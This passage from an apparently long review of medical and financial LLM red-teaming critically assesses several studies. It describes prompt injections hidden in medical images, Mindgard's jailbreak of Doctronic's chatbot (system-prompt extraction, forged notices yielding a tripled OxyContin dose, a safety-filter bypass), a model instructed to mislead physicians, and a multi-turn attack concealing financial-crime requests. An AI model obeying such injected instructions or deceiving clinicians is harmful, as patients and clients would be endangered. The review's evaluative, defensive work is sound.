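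*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tests more directly whether models can recognise a false source. The researchers wrote 500 hospital cases across 12 areas of medicine and, for each case, paired an authentic guideline excerpt with an altered version. They asked the model which version was more trustworthy, to separate its judgment of sources from its skill at finding documents or planning treatment. However, every case is medical, so even this design cannot show that medicine is more exposed than other fields that rely on authoritative sources that change, such as tax or building safety.

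A matched control would use forged documents of the same quality in one of those fields. It should also include genuine guidelines published after the model's training data ended. A model could resist every forgery by rejecting all unfamiliar sources, but it would then be useless to a doctor asking about a guideline published last month.

### Whether the attacker would need the model

In the follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues imagined malicious code in the patient's browser, perhaps in a compromised extension, that changes the patient's message before it reaches the model. An attacker with that much access could probably also rewrite the reply on the patient's screen, which would be simpler and more reliable, and would work however well the model resisted manipulation. If so, the attack's success against GPT-5 adds little to the danger, because the attacker could already control what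 the patient reads.

The result matters more where an attacker can change the model's input but not its output. Lee and colleagues mention chatbots that search the web or read patient records, and cite earlier work showing that injected text can reach a model through such documents. But they put their own injected text in the patient's message, which a model has good reason to trust more than a web page. Their 94.4% success rate therefore doesn't apply to false evidence in retrieved documents. The rate for retrieved documents could be much lower, and an estimate of it would be more useful to a hospital.

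The result also matters when a model's output leaves the browser, for instance as a summary for a doctor, because code on the patient's computer might not be able to alter that document. A patient may also paste in a guideline from the internet without knowing it is false. This involves no tampering, but the patient would paste only the false evidence, not any hidden instructions that went with it.

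Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, studied an attack that could more plausibly reach a hospital. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server, and someone could add text to a scan before it arrives. The attacker would not need access to the model or its report.

The researchers took 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and photographs of skin. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an instruction to overlook the disease. They put the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. Some of the text in the images was tiny or so faint that a person would be unlikely to notice it.

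| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers measured attack success as the increase over each model's ordinary errors, which is better than counting every missed tumour as a success for the attacker. They had chosen cancers that were easy to see, yet the models missed between 17% and 41% of them even without an attack, so no hospital should have been relying on these models to read scans.

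The hidden text was an order rather than false evidence, so a model can be misled about a patient without forged evidence. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defences, an instruction to behave ethically and a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and checked the first answer. The only significant improvement was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. They did not try the attack on non-medical images, so their results do not show whether medical images are easier to attack than others.

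### Doctronic's public chatbot

Doctronic's pilot gives a better idea of what might happen between a chatbot's bad answer and its effect on a patient. On 6 January, the Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about prescription renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). According to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and looks up the existing prescription in a pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

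Mindgard, a London security firm, began testing Doctronic three days after the announcement. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that its researchers got the chatbot to recite about 60 pages of its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users do not normally see. They then got it to accept forged official notices as additions to these instructions. Most of the notices were in the name of bodies that do not exist. The model's training data ended in June 2024, so the researchers could present each notice as news from after that date.

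In these sessions, the chatbot repeated a false claim that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. It accepted a "standard" starting dose of the opioid OxyContin that was three times the usual one. It also recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and gave instructions for making it, though Mindgard could not judge whether the chemistry was right. One of the notices, a fake announcement that Utah had lifted safety limits on AI systems, contained no medical evidence. This suggests that forged authority can work without clinical content, but Mindgard tested the announcement only together with a medical notice.

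This attack counts as a jailbreak in this reference, rather than a prompt injection, because the user was the attacker. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News (*The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*) that the result had not particularly surprised him, because language models generally struggle to separate information from instructions. Doctronic's co-chief executives agreed, and argued that Mindgard had therefore found no new risk.

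Mindgard found two problems that a test of the bare model could not have found. First, a flaw in the website let users get back into conversations that the safety filter had shut down. Second, the false dosing notice affected the summary that Doctronic sends to a physician before a video consultation. The summary recommended the tripled dose as if it were Doctronic's own advice, with no sign that the patient had introduced it. Mindgard also reported that Doctronic stores the summary and adds it to the system prompt in the patient's later chats, so the false dose could carry over to a new chat even after the patient deleted the original conversation.

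The researchers did not book a consultation or request a prescription, so they did not find out what a physician would have done with the summary.

Mindgard contacted Doctronic on 23 January, two weeks after finding the flaws, and sent the details the same day. An employee replied that the company had passed them to its internal team. Doctronic's support system then closed the case on 25 January and again on 29 January, after Mindgard had written that the flaws remained and that it intended to publish. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March, 39 days after first contacting Doctronic.

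### The replies from Doctronic and the state

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported when the findings came out that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the system in the Utah pilot. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told MedCity News that the two were "structurally different". In the pilot, the software takes the drug from the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It checks doses and interactions against outside databases and works from a fixed list of 190 drugs. Pavelle accepted that someone could make a chatbot produce unsafe text in a single session, but said "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". He told Axios that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a conversation or a note.

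If this description is accurate, the OxyContin example does not apply to renewals in Utah. Mindgard itself noted that doctors in the United States cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. It used the drug to illustrate how a false guideline could reach a physician's notes, and argued that the same method would work for other medicines.

Pavelle's point about a single session is weaker. He said that Mindgard had not changed how the system worked for other users, but Mindgard had claimed only that the false dose would carry over into the same patient's later chats. His published replies do not address that claim. Garraghan said that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion piece that takes the case for easier renewals seriously, called the difference between the two systems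 reassuring but not conclusive. That seems right, since no outsider has published an attempt to attack the pilot system.

Mindgard and Doctronic both have a commercial interest in how people read these findings. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so an alarming report about a well-known product is good advertising. Doctronic wants to expand to other states. These interests don't determine who is right, and the two companies hardly disagree on the main facts. Doctronic does not deny that the public chatbot produced the text.

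The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that a red-teaming report found potential vulnerabilities. According to the office, the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. The first assurance has little to do with Mindgard's findings, because a typical user does not forge government notices. The hard stops do address those findings, because they work the same way even when the chatbot has accepted false information.

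In a letter of 20 April, about seven weeks after Mindgard published, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The letter does not mention Mindgard, jailbreaks or security. The board's two objections, which would apply even to a system that no one could jailbreak, were that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch and that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the patient.

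The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. By August, the office had set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

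### From unsafe text to unsafe treatment

Doctronic's reply raises a problem for nearly all medical jailbreak research. An attack success rate measures how often a model produces unsafe text, but several other things have to go wrong before a patient comes to harm. For an automated prescription, one could write the chance of harm from an attempted attack roughly as:

P(harm) = P(unsafe text) × P(the text changes the decision) × P(automatic checks miss it) × P(the clinician approves it) × P(the treatment injures the patient)

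Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Lee and colleagues estimated the first at about 94% for their attack and models. If a system refuses all controlled drugs, the third is zero for OxyContin, so the overall probability is also zero, even if the chatbot is easy to manipulate. For a patient who takes a chatbot's advice at home, the two middle steps do not apply, and the patient's own judgment is the only remaining safeguard. The same unsafe answer can therefore be harmless in one product and very dangerous in another.

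Fixed checks protect best against errors visible in the prescription itself, such as the wrong drug or dose. They help less when the drug and dose are right but the patient's condition has changed. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, pointed out to Perrone that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If a false guideline led the system to disregard a patient's report of bleeding, the prescription would still match the records and might pass the interaction check. Mindgard did not try this, and few patients would have any reason to do it to themselves. But a test of the pilot should include attacks of this kind, because they target the part of the decision that depends on the conversation.

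For now, a physician would have the chance to catch it, because in the first phase of the pilot a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out. The Utah Department of Commerce says that in the second phase physicians will review each renewal soon after the system issues it, and that in the third they will check only a random sample. The Next Web puts that sample at 5–10%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which does not match the state's description. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, although Perrone had reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

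The early results for ordinary use are encouraging. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or the second reviewer agreed with 97%. When the system declined to renew and passed the case to a doctor, the reviewers considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. Nothing in the published figures suggests that anyone was trying to deceive the system, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle dishonest requests.

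### Whether physicians would notice

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well physicians resist a model instructed to mislead them. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease. Each physician made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field, with help from an AI model. Without telling the physicians, the researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards harmful choices for some of the work and towards correct ones for the rest.

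| | Model told to help | Model told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly less likely to make harmful decisions. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic manipulation.

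The researchers controlled the model and wrote its instructions, so this was not a jailbreak. They did not have to get past any safeguard, and the experiment did not test how easily an outsider could. It estimates what could happen after an attacker had taken full control of a model that physicians were consulting. That model could also argue for its position throughout a conversation and respond to a physician's doubts. A physician who receives Doctronic's summary gets a single document from a model that has accepted a false claim but has no instruction to defend it. That document is probably easier to resist, especially if the error is a tripled dose of a familiar drug rather than a fine judgment about a patient in intensive care.

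Another reason not to use 49% as the missing probability in the formula is that Barrit and colleagues compared a misleading model with one that steered physicians towards the right answer. Some of the 47-point gap may therefore reflect the second model's help. A group working without AI would show how much, and would also give hospitals the comparison they most need when deciding whether to use such a system.

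Other research suggests that an AI system's error can sway physicians without an attacker or a persuasive conversation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses. Mindgard had worried that physicians would trust Doctronic's summaries because the company advertises 99.2% agreement with clinicians. In this experiment, however, physicians' opinion of the system's reliability did not affect how much it influenced them. The timing of the advice may matter more. Researchers interviewed for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Doctronic's summary reaches the physician before the patient does, and Mindgard found that a consultation could begin within 10 to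 15 minutes of booking.

The physicians in the Utah pilot sometimes disagree with the system, so they are not simply approving whatever it recommends. This does not show whether they would catch a renewal based on a false guideline, but the state could test that while they are still reviewing every case. It could add a few altered cases to the queue, as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners, and count how many the physicians stop. The result would be most useful before the second phase, in which patients may already have the medicine by the time anyone checks.

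## Medical red-teaming that looks for wrong answers instead of broken refusals

A chatbot can give a patient bad advice without an attacker or a forged document. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and graded the replies against physicians' answers. None of the questions called for a refusal, but the share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first turn and the third. GPT-5 had the highest score on the first turn, 75 out of 100, and had lost 16 points by the third.

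### Unsafe compliance and clinical error

Most jailbreak studies measure unsafe compliance, where a model answers a request it should have refused. A clinical error, by contrast, is a wrong, biased or indiscreet answer to a request made in good faith. A judge can detect unsafe compliance mainly by knowing what the attacker wanted and checking whether the answer supplies it, but detecting a clinical error requires knowing what a competent clinician would have said.

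Refusing can be a clinical error. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) include a refusal among the model failures they report in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. GPT-4 declined to help with a question about the dose of mirtazapine, an antidepressant, for a 92-year-old woman with depression and insomnia. More refusal training would make such failures more common.

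Privacy falls between the two categories. A doctor may ask in good faith for a letter that would breach a patient's confidentiality if sent, and the model should then decline at least part of the request.

Medical researchers often use the word "jailbreak" for all of these. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), a proposed testing procedure for hospitals, groups jailbreaking with misleading details in a patient's case. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any strategy that draws out an incorrect, unsafe or biased answer. Most of that paper's "jailbreaks" break no safety rule, because no rule forbids a model from answering an exam question. Their success rates therefore cannot be compared with the 82% that Huang and colleagues reported for role-play.

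### Six ways to alter an exam question

Pan and colleagues tested 15 models for robustness, privacy, bias and invented facts, and added a sixteenth, o3-mini, to the robustness test. That test began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An automated agent then altered each question in one or more of six ways. In an appendix to the preprint, Pan and colleagues (2025) rate how plausible each alteration is in practice:

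| Alteration | What the agent does | Correct answer afterwards | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "none of the options are correct" | The new option | Low |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which treatment is *not* the best | All the other options | Low |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | Unchanged | Low |
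| Narrative distraction | Adds irrelevant remarks, perhaps about a relative or a pet | Unchanged | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Adds three sentences favouring a wrong answer, for example that colleagues prefer it | Unchanged | High |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes one number impossible, such as a temperature of 48°C | A new option saying that the text contains false information | High |

The agent had up to five rounds to get a wrong answer from the model, and it stopped as soon as it got one. After each unsuccessful round, it read the model's answer and chose another alteration or a combination to apply to the original question. The median model was led to a wrong answer on 94% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. For the most robust model, o4-mini, the figure was 69%.

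Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions without knowing how the models had answered. They judged 96% of the inverted questions and 97% of those with impossible numbers to be valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. Some answers counted as failures on the questions with extra options may therefore have been reasonable responses to faulty questions.

### What the 94% measures

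Before using any of the six alterations, the researchers told the models that more than one option could be correct, although MedQA's rules allow only one. This change alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%, and it lowered the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35%. The researchers appear to have selected the 100 questions under the original rule and attacked them under the new one. If so, these three models probably lost over a third of their correct answers before the agent did anything, and those losses count towards the 94%.

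The scoring of inverted questions raises the failure rate further, because a model must name every option that fits and gets no credit for a partial list. One of the preprint's examples is a question about why a man who had recovered from gonorrhoea could catch it again. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the first four versions correctly. In the fifth, the agent added a remark about a cousin's puppy needing vaccinations and asked which explanations were not the best. Claude named three of the four and omitted "lack of necessary vaccination". It correctly left out the best explanation, that the bacterium keeps changing its surface, but the researchers still counted the answer as a failure.

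Inversion was the most effective alteration, with an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues argue that even unrealistic puzzles are informative, because a model that understood the medicine would be able to handle them. That is a fair point about reasoning, and a model that mishandles the word "not" could well misread a clinical note. But they rated inversion as implausible in practice, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often patients would get bad advice. The main paper also gives no scores for doctors on the altered exam, and doctors might be confused by a list of "not the best" treatments too.

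Because the search stops at the first wrong answer, each model has up to five chances to fail, and some failures could be chance variation. To judge the results fairly, we need to know how often a model changes a correct answer when simply asked again, which Pan and colleagues do not report for the exam. They reduced random variation by setting every model except o3 to temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next token each time. They also repeated the whole attack three times on three models and got similar results (for o3, an average of 77.3% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points). This shows that the attack's success rate is stable, but not how many answers would have changed without the attack. Testing that would be cheap, since the attack itself cost only about $8–12 per 100 questions.

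Estimates of how often models repeat their answers vary widely across other exams. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that small models at a temperature of 0.1 repeated their answers at least 99% of the time. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* tested GPT-4o twice on a Chinese nursing exam and found that only 70% of its answers were identical.

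*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest substitute for the missing control and uses the same exam. It had five models answer 1,273 MedQA questions at temperature 0, then asked them to reconsider without hinting at another answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.1% to 0.6% for four of the models and by 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. These are net changes, so some answers that went from right to wrong may have been offset by others that went from wrong to right. Still, chance seems unlikely to explain much of a 94% failure rate.

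Manczak and colleagues also tried follow-up messages with misleading context, such as medically accurate text that made a wrong option look more likely. These messages lowered accuracy by an average of 33% to 50%, depending on the model. So the models do have a serious weakness of the kind Pan and colleagues describe, but the 94% figure exaggerates its practical importance because it combines realistic pressure with a new exam rule, logic puzzles and strict marking.

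Simple hints may matter less than Pan and colleagues suggest. Their results section calls cognitive bait "highly effective" on the exam, but their discussion calls it ineffective on the same exam. Manczak and colleagues' figures support the claim that it is ineffective for large general models. When they added this kind of hint to the original question, GPT-4.1 lost 0.4% of its accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 2.1%.

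### Open-ended questions

Pan and colleagues then used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. They selected 192 cases and the six models that scored best on them. For each case, the agent picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the user's message once to try to make the model violate it. All six models violated the chosen criterion in more than 70% of cases.

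The agent targeted a specific criterion, and an answer could fail on that point while remaining sound overall. In one of the preprint's examples, a user asked o3 to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a medical note. The agent added a remark about a neighbour's nephew who had been vomiting and had pus in his ear. In the new note, o3 wrote that the parent denied vomiting and ear drainage in the child, and it described a bulging eardrum. Nobody had supplied any of these findings, and a doctor reading the note later could easily rely on them.

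In the other example, a user in northern Norway wanted to take 40 micrograms of vitamin D a day. Gemini 2.5 Pro originally said that the dose was probably safe, given the maximum daily intake, and recommended seeing a doctor first. After the agent mentioned a colleague's aunt who had fallen ill from vitamin D because of another disease, the model put more emphasis on seeing a doctor and left out the maximum. This counted as a failure, although many physicians would probably accept the new answer.

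Asking the same question again matters more here than on the exam, because free-text answers vary more and the agent attacks a point that the model got right the first time. In one test in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), models answered 60 clinical cases ten times each, with no attack. The expected score of the worst answer was between one third and two thirds lower than that of a single answer. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three newer chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems twice, several days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.

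Inconsistency of 6% to 15% would explain only a small part of a 70% failure rate, though the studies measured different things. Repeating the question at temperature 0 would be a weak control, since the model might reproduce its answer. A better control would be to add a random irrelevant sentence, not aimed at any criterion, and see how often the model then misses the chosen point.

### Privacy, bias and invented facts

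The privacy test used 81 requests that would breach American or European privacy rules if fulfilled. The models broke the rules in 86% of cases on average. This figure comes from plain requests with no attack, although Pan and colleagues attribute it to their agents in their discussion section. The result is more worrying without an attack, because a busy clinician could send the same request. A reminder to follow the privacy rules reduced the rate to 67%.

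The requests told the model to output only the text, without commentary, which might have suppressed warnings. The researchers repeated the test without that instruction, and the rate fell only to 84%. The exam test lacks this kind of control. A "leak" here usually means that the model drafted a message someone should not send, rather than that it revealed secret data. All 81 requests were improper, so the test cannot show whether a model that refused them would also refuse legitimate messages between doctors.

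To test for bias, the researchers asked each of 415 questions five times and took the most common answer, then repeated the process with an altered version of the question. The repetition makes chance changes less likely to count. Adding a sentence such as a senior colleague's opinion changed the answer in 81% of cases, which is mostly evidence of suggestibility. Changing the patient's identity, language or emotional tone changed it in about 24%, a figure more relevant to unequal treatment. The 24% still reflects difficult cases, because the researchers chose questions likely to expose bias and the agent picked the change most likely to work.

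The test for invented facts reused 131 prompts from Chang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues' headline figure is that 74% of answers contained a false or unsupported claim or a related error, but their averages for commercial and open models imply about 67%. Applying the standard correction for the detector's known error rates to the lower figure would give 74%.

The exam and bias tests needed no judge, because a program could compare the chosen options. For the other tests, the researchers compared their automated judges with human assessments:

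| Test | Items checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 197 | 95.9% |
| Privacy | 200 | 93.0% |
| Invented facts | 260 | 81.9% |

For HealthBench and privacy, two physicians graded the items and agreed closely. For invented facts, the researchers mainly reused existing labels, and one physician removed doubtful items. The detector for invented facts was also the most sensitive to the choice of model. Measured against the physicians' labels, a version built on OpenAI's models had a kappa of 0.64, and one built on Anthropic's had 0.37. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

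### Eighty people and 376 prompts

Chang and colleagues used people instead of automated agents. They grouped 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals into teams, each with at least one physician and one technical expert. The participants wrote difficult but realistic prompts, such as requests to summarise a note, suggest a treatment or find a billing code. The organisers told them not to use hostile commands that would never occur in medical care.

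The researchers ran the resulting 376 prompts on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and on GPT-4o in September 2024. Two medical students assessed every answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 303 of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, or 20.1%:

| Version | Inappropriate answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.5% |

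About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors. The participants were trying to find failures, so the one-in-five figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT went wrong in ordinary use.

Chang and colleagues say in their abstract that 21.5% of GPT-3.5's appropriate answers became inappropriate in later models. That figure is 81 prompts out of all 376, but GPT-3.5 answered only 279 appropriately, so the correct share is 29%. However, the totals show that a prompt counted if any of the three later versions failed on it. By the same loose standard, at least one later version answered appropriately on 85 of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 had failed.

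The researchers do not report running any prompt twice on the same version, so some of these changes may be chance. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, ran a similar workshop in August 2024 and collected 32 harmful or mistaken answers. When they retried the prompts two to four months later, many failures did not recur, sometimes even on the model that had produced them. A hospital should still retest its own prompts after every update, because an average improvement can hide new errors on particular tasks.

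All these rates describe models that companies have since replaced, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the 376 prompts on current ones. Pan and colleagues came closest by testing 131 of the prompts on models from 2024 and 2025, but they chose prompts that had already produced errors. They say the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers were wrong in every case, but both models cannot have failed on every prompt, because GPT-4 without internet access gave only 62 inappropriate answers in the whole study. The fall from 100% to about 67% therefore doesn't measure progress.

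Xiao and colleagues report more recent rates, from July 2026, for a different set of questions. ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in 3.3% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6.0% and Grok 4.1 in 10.0%. On the 50 questions about emergencies, the three chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases, respectively. Good-faith questions still produce dangerous answers, though much less often than one might expect from the rates in adversarial searches.

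### What the clinicians added

Clinicians recognised errors that sounded right. One participant asked GPT-4 with internet access whether a woman with chest pain could be having a STEMI if her heart trace did not show ST elevation, the change that gives this type of heart attack its name. The model's answer was no, which follows from the definition. A reviewer pointed out that the change can take hours to appear, so an early trace without it does not rule out a STEMI. A general tester who checked the answer against a dictionary would probably have passed it.

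Spotting other errors required someone to read a record as a clinician would. According to one model's answer, a patient had never been pregnant, although her surgical history included a "C-Section". Another answer correctly referenced three real articles, but none of them supported the advice. In Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, GPT-4o, in the role of a knee surgeon, recommended a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms pointed to sciatica or another problem that the operation would not fix.

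Clinicians also knew which situations to test. Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT would say it was wrong to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but it still drafted a letter telling a man he had brain cancer, for his doctor to leave in the lobby of his workplace. A benchmark of direct questions about privacy law would miss this failure to apply the rule, but someone who writes to patients every day might well think to test for it.

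The best evidence that a general-purpose AI judge misses some medical harms is in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI software. Three clinicians wrote the scenarios, and GPT-5 graded 11 models' answers to 690 of them. Human reviewers then checked about 10% of the answers, including all those classed as high-risk. They found that GPT-5 had scored sympathetic answers too highly when they left out a necessary safety step, in cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. Feier and colleagues do not report how many scores the reviewers changed, so the size of the problem is unknown.

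Grading answers for privacy seems to require less clinical expertise. In Pan and colleagues' study, even a simple program that searched for identifying details agreed with the physicians on 81% of answers. Nobody has yet given the same models to a clinical team and a general team and compared what they found. A simpler test would be to give Chang and colleagues' published answers to reviewers without medical training and count how many of the 303 inappropriate ones they catch.

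## Financial misconduct requested in professional language

A clinician can often recognise a dangerous answer from its medical content alone. In finance, the same answer may be lawful from one firm and a breach of duty from another, so an evaluator also needs to know who is advising whom and which country's rules apply. Requests for help with misconduct can also sound like ordinary work. For example, a bank employee who asks which transactions a monitoring system misses may want to fix the gaps or exploit them.

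### Harm that depends on the rules

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard varies even within one country. In the United States, an investment adviser may have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first. A broker must act in a retail client's best interest but is not a full fiduciary, and a looser standard applies to institutional clients. A disclaimer may be enough for a general chatbot to give investment advice, but it may not satisfy the rules for a regulated firm.

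Gehrmann and colleagues all work for Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software. They had data that most sector researchers lack, from four red-teaming events on complete financial question-answering systems. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs and 772 of the 7,340 outputs as unsafe. The researchers then tested four general guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. With their default settings, the guards caught only 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs. When the researchers added financial categories to the guards' instructions, the most sensitive guard caught 35%, but it also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions, which is too many for any firm to use it as a filter.

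Detection rates were low partly because "unsafe" here included off-topic questions, which general guards aren't designed to flag. But three of the guards were also much worse at recognising content about violence, weapons and drugs, which they were built to catch, than in their developers' own tests.

*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a narrower definition of harm. All but one of the researchers work for Alibaba, most in a team that builds language models for finance. They derived 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents and wrote questions about each. They also wrote lawful questions with nearly the same wording, for example changing "how to fabricate financial statements" to "how to identify fabricated financial statements". Three financial experts labelled a sample of questions and answers. Their initial agreement was 86.9%, so even specialists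 sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful.

In one of the benchmark's examples, an employee proposes making a payment system's risk checks less sensitive for chosen partners in order to reduce false alarms. The experts considered that the change would weaken an approved control, even though reducing false alarms is a normal part of the job. Two general models and a guard model accepted the request as safe.

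Dou and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. When judging answers, GPT-5.1 scored 64 out of 100 and their own guard, FinGuard, scored 85. The scores for judging questions are less informative because 73% of the questions were violations. A guard that flagged every question would have scored 84, above GPT-5.1's 74 and not far below FinGuard's 90. FinGuard also had the advantage of being trained on data from the same process that produced the test.

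These two studies are still the best evidence that a general judge misses some financial harms, but they mostly test whether a filter can recognise a violation, not whether an attacker can persuade a model to help commit one.

### Concealing the risk over several turns

*Learning to Conceal Risk* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Bloomberg and American universities, describes an attack developed for finance. The attack first presents a harmful request as professional work. A language model then asks up to five follow-up questions, adapting them to the target's replies and refusals. A small separate model, the controller, sets how openly each question expresses the illegal aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. It learns from earlier conversations in which the attack succeeded.

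The researchers tested the attack on FinRisk-Bench, their set of 522 requests about fraud, insider trading, market manipulation, money laundering, tax evasion and getting around regulations. They took 240 requests (46%) from five general benchmarks, so general testing already covered some financial crime. GPT-4o wrote another 240 and produced the remaining 42 by giving a malicious purpose to questions from financial institutions' help pages. Three regulatory experts reviewed everything GPT-4o had written.

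They compared the attack with nine published ones on the same requests and nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Method | Average of nine models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk concealment with controller | multi-turn, professional wording | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Risk concealment without controller | multi-turn, professional wording | 93.2% | 71.1% |
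| X-Teaming | multi-turn, planned by several models | 88.4% | 81.6% |
| CodeChameleon | request disguised as a coding task | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepInception | nested fiction | 34.0% | 0% |
| Crescendo | gradual escalation | 26.8% | 0% |

The new attack had the highest average, but on Claude Sonnet 4, where it was least successful, X-Teaming did slightly better and a coding disguise did about as well. Neither of those two methods was designed for finance. The new attack's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer input tokens, about 13,000 on GPT-4o compared with 56,000 for X-Teaming.

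The table has no row for plain requests, so it does not show how often the models would have helped without an attack. The comparison may also favour the new method, because GPT-4.1 judged every attack and also provided the new method with feedback during the conversation on whether it had succeeded yet. The rival methods may have been designed around different criteria.

Another limitation was that the judge read the conversation but apparently not the original harmful request, the reverse of the usual arrangement. It could decide whether an answer contained specific and risky advice, but not whether the answer fulfilled the original request.

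Cheng and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4.1, against three people with a financial background, using 200 conversations with GPT-4o. It agreed with their majority verdict 97.5% of the time. A judge that always answered "success" would have agreed 97% of the time, because the people counted 194 of the conversations as successes. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 recognised only three of the six failures.

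### The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score

A success rate gives a vague hint about tax evasion the same weight as a detailed plan for it. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, proposed a score that also reflects severity. All three work for Domyn, an AI company whose model was one of the nine they tested.

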